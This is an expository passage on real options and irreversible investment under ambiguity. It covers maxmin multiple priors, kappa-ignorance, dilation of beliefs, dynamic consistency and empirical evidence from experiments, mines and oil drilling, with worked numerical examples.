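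No single probability can explain both choices. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red must think fewer than half of its balls are red, and therefore that more than half are black. The same person should then choose the unknown urn when betting on black. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that accounts for it. The decision-maker uses a set of probability distributions, called multiple priors, instead of one. They judge each act by its lowest expected utility over the set, and choose the act for which this is highest. The rule is called maxmin for that reason. For an act f, a set of distributions Δ and a utility function u, the value is

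U(f) = min E_q[u(f)], taken over every distribution q in Δ

Suppose a person who cares only about average payoffs thinks that between 30 and 70 per cent of the balls in the unknown urn are red. A $100 prize for drawing red from that urn is worth $30 to them, and so is a $100 prize for drawing black. Either bet is worth $50 with the known urn.

A person may use a wide range of probabilities because they know little or because they are very cautious, and a drawback of the rule is that it does not separate the two.

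### The widget firm without reliable odds

Nishimura and Ozaki's *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) applied maxmin to irreversible investment, starting with a two-period example based on Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory. The same reasoning works for the $800 factory. Suppose the firm no longer trusts the even odds and thinks the chance of a price rise may be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. The worst case is 40 per cent, whether it builds now or waits. The table compares this with an increase in risk, where the odds stay even but next year's price will be $160 or $40.

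| | Original example | More risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| Wait a year | $386 | $436 | $309 |
| Gain from waiting | $86 | $136 | $109 |

More risk strengthens the case for waiting by making the right to wait more valuable, as in the standard models. Ambiguity also strengthens it, because it lowers the value of building by $100 but the value of waiting by only $77. A firm that waits loses nothing further when the price falls, so a greater chance of a fall matters less to it.

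### A range of growth rates

Nishimura and Ozaki modelled a project whose prospects keep changing, using a form of ambiguity that Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein had developed and named κ-ignorance (kappa-ignorance). Suppose a project's yearly profit π follows geometric Brownian motion, with average growth rate g and volatility σ. A firm that does not fully trust this model allows for an error θ, which makes the true growth rate g − σθ. The error can change from moment to moment but always lies between −κ and κ, so the firm thinks growth may be anywhere from g − κσ to g + κσ.

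The firm considers only distributions that agree with the original model about which events are impossible, so only the growth rate is in doubt. A different volatility would show in the ups and downs of profits over even a short period, and the original model rules such paths out. A different growth rate is much harder to detect. With a volatility of 20 per cent, 25 years of records leave a typical error of 4 percentage points in the estimate of growth, which equals κσ when κ is 0.2. A κ of 0.1 corresponds to the error left after 100 years of records. Even a small κ is therefore plausible for a new product, which has a much shorter record.

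Since faster growth is always good for this firm, the worst case is always g − κσ. As Hellmann and Thijssen explain it, Chen and Epstein's main insight is that the payoffs can be valued as if the worst-case process were the true one. This works because the error at each moment doesn't depend on earlier errors. The firm's worst case for next year is therefore the same today as it will be when next year comes, so the firm has no reason to abandon its plan.

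Nishimura and Ozaki's firm owns a patent and must pay a sunk cost I for a factory before it can use it. With a discount rate r, the finished factory is worth

W = π / (r − g + κσ)

The denominator of this fraction is the payout rate. The standard threshold formula, W* = I·β/(β − 1), still holds with this payout rate, so ambiguity has the same effect on the decision as lower growth would.

Suppose the discount rate is 8 per cent, growth is 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. The last column of the table gives the value of the right to invest if the factory costs $100 and profits are currently $8 a year.

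| κ | Worst-case growth | Worst-case value of the factory, per dollar of yearly profit | Value at which to invest, as a multiple of cost | Yearly profit at which to invest, as a share of cost | Value of the right to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $25.00 | 2.78 | 11.1% | $106 |
| 0.1 | 2% | $16.67 | 2.00 | 12.0% | $44 |
| 0.2 | 0% | $12.50 | 1.64 | 13.1% | $18 |

As ambiguity grows, the required profit rises while the required multiple of the factory's value falls. The firm invests when profit reaches the required level, because profit is what it observes. The multiple falls only because the firm values the factory more pessimistically. When κ is 0.1, the firm invests at a profit of $12 and values the factory at $200. Someone who trusted the 4 per cent growth rate would value it at $300, more than the $278 at which a firm without ambiguity invests.

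The multiple falls because slower expected growth raises the payout rate and therefore the cost of waiting, which alone would bring investment forward. But a dollar of current profit is also worth less, because the firm expects less profit to follow. Between κ = 0 and κ = 0.2, the multiple falls by about two-fifths and the value of a dollar of current profit falls by half, so the firm needs more profit before it invests.

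The same balance of gains and losses at the threshold as in the standard model also gives the required profit:

π* = (r + ½σ²β) × I

The second term is the value of still being able to respond if profits fall. It is 3.1, 4.0 and 5.1 per cent of the cost for the three values of κ. It rises because a firm that assumes slower growth thinks profits are more likely to fall and stay low, so it gains more from not having paid yet.

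### How ambiguity differs from risk

If volatility rises from 20 to 30 per cent and there is no ambiguity, the required profit in this example rises from 11.1 to 14.3 per cent of the cost, and the value of the right to invest rises from $106 to $115. The finished factory is still worth $200. Ambiguity also raises the required profit, but it reduces the value of both the right and the factory. A company buying a patent whose market is hard to predict would therefore be right to pay more if the unpredictability is risk, and less if it is ambiguity and the company is averse to it.

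Nishimura and Ozaki's result for risk assumes no ambiguity. With enough ambiguity, more risk can make an opportunity less valuable. If κ stays at 0.1, raising the volatility to 30 per cent reduces worst-case growth, g − κσ, from 2 to 1 per cent, and the value of the right to invest falls from $44 to about $37.

The reason for waiting also differs from the one Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm observes how its profits change, but it never becomes surer of the growth rate, because κ is constant. The extra delay comes from the lower value the firm places on future profits, and better forecasts would not shorten it. An outsider could not tell this firm from one that was sure profits would grow at 2 per cent.

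It also resembles a firm that trusts the original growth rate but demands a higher return for bearing risk. Trojanowska and Kort (2010) show in *The Worst Case for Real Options* that κ acts as an extra return required for each unit of volatility. In the example with κ = 0.1, this adds 2 percentage points to the firm's discount rate, so a dollar of yearly profit growing at 4 per cent is worth $16.67, as in the table.

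Many firms expand gradually instead of building one factory. Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, prove that such a firm also has a single best plan under multiple priors, which it can find by working with the worst case. They give the plan explicitly for κ-ignorance.

### Whether investing ends the ambiguity

Nishimura and Ozaki had earlier found the opposite effect in a model of job search, where workers accept an offer sooner when wage offers are more ambiguous. They explained that a worker ends uncertainty by accepting a job, while a firm starts to face it by building a factory.

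Miao and Wang (2011, *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control*) put both results into one model. In each period, a decision-maker either takes a final payoff or continues. Ambiguity always lowers the value of the opportunity, but its effect on timing depends on whether it affects stopping or continuing more. If the final payoff is known when the decision-maker takes it, ambiguity reduces only the value of waiting, so they act sooner. If the payoff is itself ambiguous, they may act later.

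Their three-period example shows the first case. An investor can pay $145 for a project now worth $100, whose value will rise or fall by half in each of the next two periods. The investor receives the project's value immediately on buying it, and a dollar in one period is worth only 20 cents in the period before. Suppose the value has risen once, to $150, so buying now gains $5. If the value rose again, it would reach $225, and buying would gain $80. If the chance of a rise is one half, waiting is worth half of $80, times 0.2, or $8, so the investor should wait. An investor who thinks the chance may be either one half or one quarter uses one quarter. Waiting is then worth $4, so this investor buys now.

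Miao and Wang also derive general formulas for an investor who gives a weight of 1 − ε to one distribution and allows the remaining ε to go to any distribution. Under maxmin, the investor puts this remainder on the worst outcome. Suppose an asset costs $100, its value is drawn independently each year with all values from $0 to $200 equally likely, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Without ambiguity, the investor should buy when the value reaches $152. The threshold falls to $150 if ε is 0.1 and to $140 if ε is 0.5. If ε is 1, the investor expects the worst value in every future year, so waiting is worthless and the ordinary NPV rule applies.

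Now suppose that the $100 buys a plant whose profit each year is drawn independently from between $0 and $20. The investor remains exposed to ambiguity for as long as the plant runs. Without ambiguity, the investor should buy in a year when the profit is at least $15.20. With ε at only 0.1, this threshold rises to about $19.10.

The same reasoning applies to leaving a market. A loss-making firm that would receive a known sum for closing closes earlier when its future profits are ambiguous, since staying open looks worse. If the ambiguity is about what the firm would get by closing, it stays open longer. Miao and Wang suggest that ambiguity about demand might explain why many information technology firms closed quickly in the early 2000s, but they do not test this.

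A firm considering an irreversible investment has to ask whether investing will resolve the uncertainty it faces. Buying an asset that it can resell at a known price resolves it, but uncertainty usually remains after a firm starts operating a new kind of plant.

### Projects with a limited life

Ambiguity that continues after the firm invests can also hasten investment if the project has a limited life. Trojanowska and Kort studied a firm whose right to invest never expires but whose project earns profits for only a fixed number of years. The table applies their formula to the earlier example and shows the yearly profit at which the firm should invest, as a share of the cost.

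| κ | Project lasts 10 years | Project lasts 30 years | Project lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7% | 15.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 26.6% | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.3 | 22.9% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

As ambiguity increases, the required profit falls throughout for the ten-year project, but falls and then rises for the thirty-year project. Trojanowska and Kort attribute this to two opposing effects of slower assumed growth. It makes waiting for higher profits less valuable, which lowers the required profit, but it also makes the completed project less valuable, which raises the required profit. A short project's profits have little time to grow, so slower growth reduces its value less. As κ goes from 0 to 0.2, the project's value per dollar of current profit falls by about a sixth if it lasts ten years, but by half if it lasts forever. The benefit of waiting falls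 equally steeply in both cases because the firm can wait as long as it likes.

Trojanowska and Kort also calculated how likely the firm is to invest by a given date. In their example, ambiguity can make investment more likely over a short period but makes it less likely over a long one. If κ is large enough, the firm may never invest. These probabilities assume that growth really is as slow as the firm fears. If growth turns out to be 4 per cent, a ten-year project with a lower required profit starts sooner.

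The model is meant for industries where technology soon makes a project obsolete. It applies to a firm that can start the same short project at any later date and earn whatever the market then offers. If the opportunity will disappear, the firm loses more by waiting than it does in the model.

### Investors who also consider the best case

Maxmin gives no weight to good possibilities, but some investors are more hopeful. Schröder (2011), in *Investment under ambiguity with the best and worst in mind*, cites a survey by Amar Bhidé in which successful entrepreneurs were very confident and showed little aversion to ambiguity. He therefore studies an investor who gives some weight to the best growth rate in the range and the rest to the worst.

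He found that a little optimism can reverse the effect of ambiguity. If κ is 0.1 in the earlier example, growth may be anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent, and a dollar of yearly profit is worth $16.67 in the worst case and $50 in the best. An investor who gives the best case a weight of one quarter values it at $25, the same as without ambiguity. With any greater weight, ambiguity raises the investor's valuation of the project, so they are willing to invest at a lower profit. If κ is 0.15, a weight of one eighth is enough to bring the value back to $25.

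Schröder explains that a project's value can't fall below zero, which limits the possible loss but not the possible gain. The gain is so large here because the project lasts forever and its best-case growth rate approaches the discount rate. For a ten-year project, a κ of 0.1 makes the project look more valuable only if the investor gives the best case a weight of at least 47 per cent.

These results are for an investor who must invest now or never. When the investor can choose when to invest, Schröder could solve the problem only for a complete pessimist, who behaves as in Nishimura and Ozaki's model, and a complete optimist, who invests earlier than without ambiguity. A κ of 0.1 lowers the optimist's required profit from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent of the cost. An investor who mixes the two views may make a plan today and want to abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened, and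 the usual method of solving the problem backwards from the future then fails.

### Averaging over the possible models

Klibanoff and colleagues introduced another approach in 2005, in which the decision-maker gives weights to the possible models instead of considering only the extremes. The decision-maker works out the average payoff under each model, applies a function v to each average, and takes the weighted average of the results. Applying the inverse of v converts this back into money. If v is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

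Suppose selling an asset on a certain date would bring $200 on average under one model and $50 under another, and the seller gives the two models equal weight. A seller indifferent to ambiguity values the sale at $125, one whose v is the logarithm values it at $100, and one who uses maxmin values it at $50.

Recent work on timing uses this "smooth" approach. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024) applies it to deciding when to sell an asset. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025) applies it to managing stocks of goods because it lets the decision-maker revise beliefs as information arrives. In the κ-ignorance models, by contrast, the range of growth rates is as wide after 20 years of profits as on the first day.

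## Whether waiting still pays when news can widen the range of probabilities

The value of waiting depends on free news never making a decision-maker worse off. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known argument for this, which is that someone who gives each event a single probability should always look at free evidence before a final choice. They can still follow the plan they would have chosen without it, and because their possible later beliefs average out to their current ones, that plan looks as good on average as before. This argument can fail for someone with multiple priors, who gives an event a range of probabilities. Some news widens that range whatever it turns out to be, and a person who foresees this may pay not to hear it.

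### A fair coin whose odds become unknown

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and an unrelated event E has a probability p that could be anything from 0 to 1. A witness reports only whether the two match, meaning that the coin landed heads and E happened, or it landed tails and E did not. The chance of a match is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. The chance of heads is therefore:

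- after a match: ½p ÷ ½ = p
- after no match: ½(1 − p) ÷ ½ = 1 − p

Before the report, the chance of heads was exactly ½. After either report, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, say that news dilates an event if, whatever the news turns out to be, the new range for the event's probability contains the old range and extends beyond it. In their example, someone tosses a coin twice, and each toss has an even chance of heads, but nobody knows how the two tosses are related. Seeing the first toss changes the probability of heads on the second from ½ to anything between 0 and 1.

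The widget firm could be in the same position. Suppose its lease is about to expire, so it must build the $800 factory this month or never. If the chance of a price rise is c, building is worth 1,000c − 200 dollars. The price has an even chance of rising, so building is worth $300. Before the lease expires, a forecaster will announce for free whether the price will rise or fall. The forecaster predicts each half the time, but the firm has only a range for how often the forecasts are right. The firm uses the maxmin rule and revises each of its priors when it hears the forecast.

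| How often forecasts are right | Chance of a rise after "rise" | Chance of a rise after "fall" | What the firm does | Worst-case value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | Builds | $300 |
| 10–90% | 10–90% | 10–90% | Never builds | $0 |
| 70–95% | 70–95% | 5–30% | Builds after "rise" | $250 |
| 85–95% | 85–95% | 5–15% | Builds after "rise" | $325 |

With the 10–90 per cent forecaster, the firm fears a loss of $100 after either forecast, so it gives up a project it valued at $300 the day before. It would pay up to $300 to avoid hearing the forecast. Waiting for the news therefore has a quasi-option value (QOV) of minus $300, whereas the QOV can never be negative with a single prior.

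The 70–95 per cent forecaster causes no dilation, because neither of the new ranges includes the original 50 per cent, but still costs the firm $50. The loss arises because the firm's worst case changes once it hears the forecast. After a forecast of "fall", the worst case is that the forecaster is right 95 per cent of the time, so building would lose $150 and the firm does not build. Before the forecast, the worst case for a plan to build only after "rise" is that the forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time, and building would then gain $100 even after "fall".

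Dilation requires the priors to disagree about whether the news makes the event more or less likely. The 10–90 per cent forecaster, for example, may be usually right or usually wrong. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that, for ranges built around a uniform distribution, whether dilation occurs depends on the shape of the set of priors, not its size. But a person whose priors disagree about any event, and who can toss coins independent of it, can always construct an event that dilates.

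In a published comment on the paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation creates no new uncertainty. The person never knew how the event and the news were connected, and that ignorance shows only when the news arrives. The widget firm knew the odds of a price rise, but not how a forecast would change them. This explains the wider range, though it does not make giving up the $300 project any more sensible.

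Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects events that people care about. They advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it. They also cite a study of expert systems, which suggested not gathering the information that causes dilation.

### A plan that its maker abandons

*Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) describes the same problem for an owner deciding when to sell an asset. The asset's price moves up or down in each of two periods. The owner can sell for $3 after a first move up or $1 after a first move down. An owner who waits until the end gets $6 if the price moved once in each direction, and nothing otherwise. The owner has two priors, one in which each move is up with probability one-third and one in which that probability is two-thirds.

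Under either prior, the chance of one move up and one down is four-ninths, so a plan to hold to the end is worth $2.67. No other plan has a better worst case. But after a first move up, the worst case is that the second move is also likely to be up, which makes holding worth only $2, so the owner abandons the plan and sells for $3.

An owner who foresees this values the asset at only $2.33 at the start. Under the original plan, the owner would refuse an initial offer of $2.50 and hold the asset, but an owner who works backwards from the last decision would accept it. Economists call such departures from the original plan dynamically inconsistent.

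The $2.33 figure comes from assuming a one-third chance that the first move is up and a two-thirds chance that an upward move is followed by another. Neither prior combines those two probabilities.

### Committing to the plan, or widening the set

One solution is to make the plan binding. The asset's owner could sign a contract not to sell early, and the widget firm could hire the builder before the forecast. Good's conclusion then holds again, because a firm that can bind itself to ignore the forecast loses nothing by hearing it. However, the firm must then build even when, given its beliefs at the time, it would rather not.

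Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent reach a similar result with models of robust control, which come from engineering. They change how the set of priors responds to news, making the revised set depend on the plan chosen at the start, so the decision-maker generally has no reason to leave that plan.

Many decision-makers cannot bind themselves to a plan. For them, *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) restricts the set of priors. Each prior consists of beliefs about the next piece of news and beliefs about what would follow each possible piece. A set is rectangular if combining the first part of any prior in it with the second part of any others, even a different one for each piece of news, always gives a prior in the set. Epstein and Schneider proved that a person who uses maxmin at every date is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and they revise each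 prior in it by Bayes' rule. The κ-ignorance model of investment uses a rectangular set, so its firm never wants to abandon its plan.

Adding the missing combinations makes any set rectangular. In the asset example, the chance of an upward move can then be one-third or two-thirds at each point, whatever it is at the others. The value of holding to the end falls from $2.67 to $2, and the best plan is worth $2.33 from the start.

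The added priors can be strange. For the 10–90 per cent forecaster, they include one in which the chance of a price rise is 10 per cent after either forecast, and therefore 10 per cent overall. Although the firm knew that the odds were even, it must now value building at minus $100 before it hears any forecast. It therefore rejects the project from the start, which is the only reason it no longer changes its mind.

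Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this difficulty in an example with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest blue or green. Suppose a person thinks there are between 15 and 45 blue balls. A bet on blue or green has a known two-thirds chance of winning, while a bet on red or green could have a chance as low as one-half, so the first seems better. If the person then learns that the ball is not green, the worst-case chance is 40 per cent for red and 33 per cent for blue, so they now prefer the second bet. Making the set of probabilities rectangular removes the conflict by lowering the worst case for blue or green to 44 per cent, below the one-half for red or green, so the person prefers the second bet from the start.

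They conclude that dynamic consistency is a doubtful requirement in some settings and a natural one in others. It is natural when people already think one step at a time, as when they ask how far a price may move next month. They also distinguish the set of models that a person thinks possible from the larger set that represents the person's choices. The larger set includes the effects of working backwards, so its strange members need not reflect what anyone believes about the world.

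A third response keeps the set of models unchanged and has the decision-maker plan around their own future changes of mind. *Timing Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* studies how such a person decides when to stop. The best plan that no later self would want to abandon is robust to small changes in the set, while the incentives of someone who does not look ahead are fragile to them.

Replacing maxmin with another rule does not remove the problem either. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive a condition similar to rectangularity for the approach that averages over models. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that working backwards, combined with the usual form of the assumption that people prefer better outcomes, always implies constant absolute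 ambiguity aversion, so a person's dislike of ambiguity cannot weaken as they become better off.

### When to stop, given a rectangular set

With rectangular priors, most of the standard theory of waiting survives. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, extended to them the method of working backwards from the final date. Let Xₜ be the payoff from stopping at time t, and Uₜ the value of the opportunity at that time. At the final date they are equal, and before that

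Uₜ = max(Xₜ, min E[Uₜ₊₁])

where the minimum is over the priors in the set, given what the person knows at time t. It is optimal to stop as soon as Xₜ equals Uₜ. The rule also holds without a final date, provided that it leads the person to stop eventually under every prior.

Riedel also proved that the person acts like someone who holds one particular prior from the set, the worst case for that problem. In one example, a driver wants to park as near as possible to a landing stage and cannot turn back. If the driver knows only that the chance of a space being free is between 1 and 2 per cent, they should assume 1 per cent, start looking 68 spaces before the landing stage, and take the first free space. If the chance were known to be 2 per cent, they should wait until they were 34 spaces away to start looking. Ambiguity about future opportunities therefore makes the driver stop sooner, as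 it did Miao and Wang's investor who receives a known payoff.

The worst case depends on the problem, so the same person may act on a low probability in one decision and a high one in another. The worst case is easy to find when a higher chance of success is always better, as when looking for a parking space.

A fixed rectangular set also restores Good's conclusion. A person who works backwards chooses the action with the better worst case after each piece of news, so their plan is worth at least as much as one that ignores the news. But the set depends on which news the person expects. For the widget firm awaiting the 10–90 per cent forecaster, the QOV is zero if the firm uses the widened set both with and without the forecast, and minus $300 if, without the forecaster, it would have trusted the even odds.

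### Quasi-option value under ambiguity

Environmental economists have mostly found that quasi-option value stays positive under ambiguity. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, extended Arrow, Fisher and Henry's concept to a planner whose likelihoods need not add up to one. Such a planner might give red and black a likelihood of 0.3 each when drawing from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Economists call these likelihoods a capacity and use the Choquet integral to average payoffs over it. Basili describes the resulting value as an uncertainty premium for preservation.

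Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, find that quasi-option value is positive for investments that deplete natural resources, and that it raises the value of delay by an amount that depends on the planner's attitude to ambiguity. They also propose a way to estimate its upper bound from the bid and ask prices of the project's output (what dealers will pay for it and what they charge), and apply this method to an offshore oil lease.

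The forest example shows how the QOV can be positive. The forest will be worth 0 or 30 in the second period, and a motorway would be worth 10. Suppose the chance that the forest is valuable is between 40 and 60 per cent, and the government will learn the truth before the second period. Because this news settles the question, it cannot widen the range of probabilities. Under maxmin, preserving now is worth 4 + 12 = 16 without the news and 4 + 18 = 22 with it. The QOV is therefore 6, compared with 5 when the odds were known to be even.

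But preserving is better than building now by only 2 instead of 4. Building now is still worth 20, and a government that dislikes ambiguity puts a lower value on a forest whose worth is in doubt. A larger QOV therefore does not always mean a stronger reason to wait. QOV also may not be positive when the news only shifts the probabilities, as the first two forecasters show.

### Whether aversion to news discredits the theory

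In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat such behaviour as a reason to reject the whole approach, which regards the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment as rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that anyone who accepts this view must also accept sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information, which most economists would consider absurd. They also argue that "beliefs" in the theory have little in common with what economists usually mean by the word. In their view, Ellsberg's subjects apply a rule of thumb that works in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have rigged it.

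Etner, Jeleva and Tallon note in *Decision theory under uncertainty* (2009) that leading authors in the field replied in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who proposed maxmin, argued jointly with Andrew Postlewaite that choosing a single prior without evidence is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than acting as if one knew the odds.

The two sides disagree about which requirement of rationality to give up. The widget firm refuses free news because it uses maxmin, revises every prior, and cannot commit in advance. Commitment removes the problem but requires the firm to act against its current judgement. A rectangular set of priors also removes it but requires the firm to doubt odds that it knows. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism is strongest against a firm that accepts neither drawback and still calls its choices rational. It gives less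 reason to think the firm should have picked a single figure for the forecaster's accuracy, since nothing in the example supports one figure over another. The firm could instead pay to find out the forecaster's record, because a forecaster known to be right more than 80 per cent of the time is worth hearing.

### Staying put unless every prior agrees

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory*, drops the assumption that a person can always say which of two options is better. One option is better only if it has the higher expected value under every prior. Where the priors disagree, Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that the person leaves the status quo only for something better.

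If the widget firm thinks the chance of a price rise is between 40 and 60 per cent, building the $800 factory now is worth between $200 and $400 more than never building. But waiting a year is better than building now at every probability in that range, so the firm waits without needing inertia to decide.

Inertia matters if the factory costs $650. Building now is then $5 better than waiting if the chance of a rise is 60 per cent, and $14 worse if it is 40 per cent. Neither choice is better under both priors, so a firm that has not yet committed waits. If the firm has already ordered the factory and can cancel at no cost, the payoffs are the same, but the status quo is to build, so the firm builds.

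Inertia can also keep dilation from overturning a plan. Before the firm hears the 10–90 per cent forecaster, building the $800 factory is better than letting the lease expire under every prior. Afterwards, building is better under some priors and worse under others. If the status quo is the plan to build, the firm still builds, because dropping the plan is not better under every prior. If the status quo is the empty site, the firm gives up a $300 project, as it did under maxmin.

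Bewley's rule therefore needs a status quo that people can identify without first deciding what to do. An existing contract or an untouched forest may provide one. But suppose that the sea will soon flood a stretch of farmland unless the government builds a barrier that would destroy a salt marsh. If some priors make losing the marsh worse and others make losing the farmland worse, then under the rule the government would save the marsh if the status quo is not building, and the farmland if the status quo is the present use of the land. The rule does not specify which description to use.

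## Do people, firms and governments wait as the theory says?

Economists have tested whether students in laboratories and companies with mines or oil wells wait when the models imply they should. They mostly do, but beginners commit too early, and field data rarely show whether a firm is waiting for information or is averse to risk or short of money. Governments accept the case for waiting in their official guidance but seldom estimate the value of waiting.

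### Students with a button to press

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested Henry's theorem on students. Each student made a portfolio decision, which could be more or less irreversible, and later an investment decision. Students who expected more information before the second decision took a less irreversible position in the first, as Henry predicted. In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) made no assumption about how the students reason and found that the effect is also compatible with people who do not maximise expected utility. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but they are weaker evidence that students worked out what the information was worth, because a student who liked to keep options open would have made the same choices.

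Testing whether people wait the right amount requires a problem with a known best answer. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) used McDonald and Siegel's problem of when to invest in a project whose value varies at random. The subjects were 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who each played 80 rounds. In each round, a line on the screen showed the project's value, which started equal to the project's cost and changed about five times a second. A student who clicked to invest earned the value minus the cost. Each time the value changed, the opportunity had a 0.3 or 0.7 per cent chance of vanishing, depending on the group, so a round lasted about a minute or half a minute on average. This risk took the place of an interest rate.

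Four groups faced different combinations of volatility, drift and risk of expiry, chosen so that the best threshold differed between groups. The table gives the threshold as a premium over cost, so a premium of 50 per cent means investing when the project is worth one and a half times its cost.

| Group | Best premium | Average premium, rounds 1–20 | Average premium, rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
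| Low | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 80% |

These averages account for the 56 per cent of rounds in which the opportunity vanished before the student invested. Students holding out for a high premium lost more opportunities that way, so averaging only the completed investments would understate the premium students were waiting for. Oprea and colleagues corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

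Students ranked the four situations correctly from the start, but in the three where patience mattered most they began by investing far too early. The High group's average eventually reached the best premium, but the spread of individual premiums in that group roughly quadrupled between the first 20 rounds and the last 20. By the end, some students were investing much too early while others held out for far too high a premium. Waiting too long cost little in that group, so its members got only weak feedback when they did so.

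Oprea and colleagues found that students raised their premium after investing too soon and lowered it after losing an opportunity. The estimates suggest that they reacted more strongly, per point lost, to losing an opportunity. In simulations, learning this way led close to the best premium in all four groups, while a learner who reacted equally to both kinds of loss ended up further from it in three of them. The published version, *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), reported the same pattern.

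The laboratory experiment also largely rules out the explanations that complicate the field studies. Nobody had to borrow, and Oprea and colleagues calculated that risk aversion could play at most a minor role. But the students had 80 tries with immediate feedback, while a government deciding whether to flood a valley has only one. The students' early rounds are therefore a better guide than their later ones to how a government might behave without a formal analysis.

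### Copper mines and the trouble with thresholds

Mining companies have more practice and much more at stake. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* (Harchaoui and Lasserre, 2001) examined when Canadian copper mines invested in capacity and how much they built. In its model, a company chooses a mine's size and technology once, then runs it at full capacity until the ore is gone. Only the copper price is uncertain. The company compares the value of the mine at today's price with the value of keeping the right to build it later, which gives the copper price that triggers investment.

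Harchaoui and Lasserre found the companies' decisions compatible with this trigger price, and the model explained the size and timing of the investments. In a 1995 version, they also reported a test that rejected the net present value (NPV) rule. The 2001 article adds simulations in which the copper price tends to return to an average level, and these suggest that the findings do not depend on the assumed behaviour of prices.

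A trigger price above the break-even price does not by itself show that a company values the chance to learn. If a project costs $100, the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent, and volatility is 20 per cent, the best plan is to invest when the project is worth $200 and yields $8 a year. A manager who has never heard of real options but requires an 8 per cent return on the $100 cost will invest on the same day. The manager may require that return because they dislike risk or because the bank charges 8 per cent.

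The two managers behave differently if volatility changes. At 40 per cent volatility, the first should wait until the project yields about $15 a year, while the second will still invest at $8. Studies of how firms react to changes in price volatility are therefore more informative than studies of the threshold alone.

### Gold mines that close and reopen

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised*, followed 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997, and searched news reports and company accounts for the reason behind each closure. Most closures had causes unrelated to waiting, such as exhausted ore, floods or strikes. But companies attributed 86 closures to a low gold price, and reopened 10 mines for economic reasons.

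Owners were slow both to close mines and to reopen them, as Brennan and Schwartz's model of a mine implies. Moel and Tufano estimate that a mine with average characteristics had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 per cent chance if it had been closed, after allowing for lasting differences between mines. As expected, higher running costs lowered both chances, to 84.1 and 8.5 per cent for a mine whose costs were one standard deviation above the average.

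The model also implies that greater volatility in the gold price should make owners slower both to close open mines and to reopen closed ones. The evidence for this is weaker. A rise of one standard deviation in volatility increased the chance that an open mine stayed open from 91.5 to 94 per cent, but in most versions of the analysis this effect was statistically significant only at a lenient level. For closed mines, the estimated effect was in the predicted direction but could easily have been due to chance.

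Moel and Tufano then used the data up to 1996 to predict which mines would be open in 1997. Their model was right for 91 per cent of the mines, against 72 per cent for a forecast that every mine would stay as it was, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also correctly predicted 78 per cent of the openings and closings, though comparing the two forecasts on this measure is not a fair test because the simple one never predicts a change. The stronger evidence is that the model's predictions became substantially worse when volatility was left out.

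This is evidence that companies do more than recalculate the NPV each year, since that calculation does not include volatility. It does not rule out risk aversion. Moel and Tufano point out that Dixit's model of entry and exit, with risk-averse owners, gives the same list of predictions as Brennan and Schwartz's, so the two models cannot be distinguished with their data.

Financial constraints are harder still to rule out. Whether a company closed a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were, which an owner who valued each mine as a separate option would ignore. Moel and Tufano found no sign that this link came from mines sharing facilities in the same region, and suspected that it reflected how companies divide capital among their activities. They concede that any reluctance to close, whatever its source, looks in the data like a high cost of closing. A manager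 attached to the mine that made their career would respond as slowly as one waiting to see how the gold price moves.

### Drilling for oil in Texas

Kellogg measured how firms drilling for oil in Texas respond to expected volatility in the price of oil. Kellogg inferred that volatility from the prices of options on future oil, which cost more when traders expect larger price movements. The study concentrated on fields with a single operator, where a firm has no reason to delay in the hope that a neighbour will drill first and reveal what is underground.

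Firms drilled less when expected price volatility rose, and by about as much as the theory prescribes. The market's volatility forecasts explained their drilling better than estimates from past price movements did, which suggests that firms were looking ahead. Kellogg calculated that a firm ignoring changes in volatility would lose an economically significant amount.

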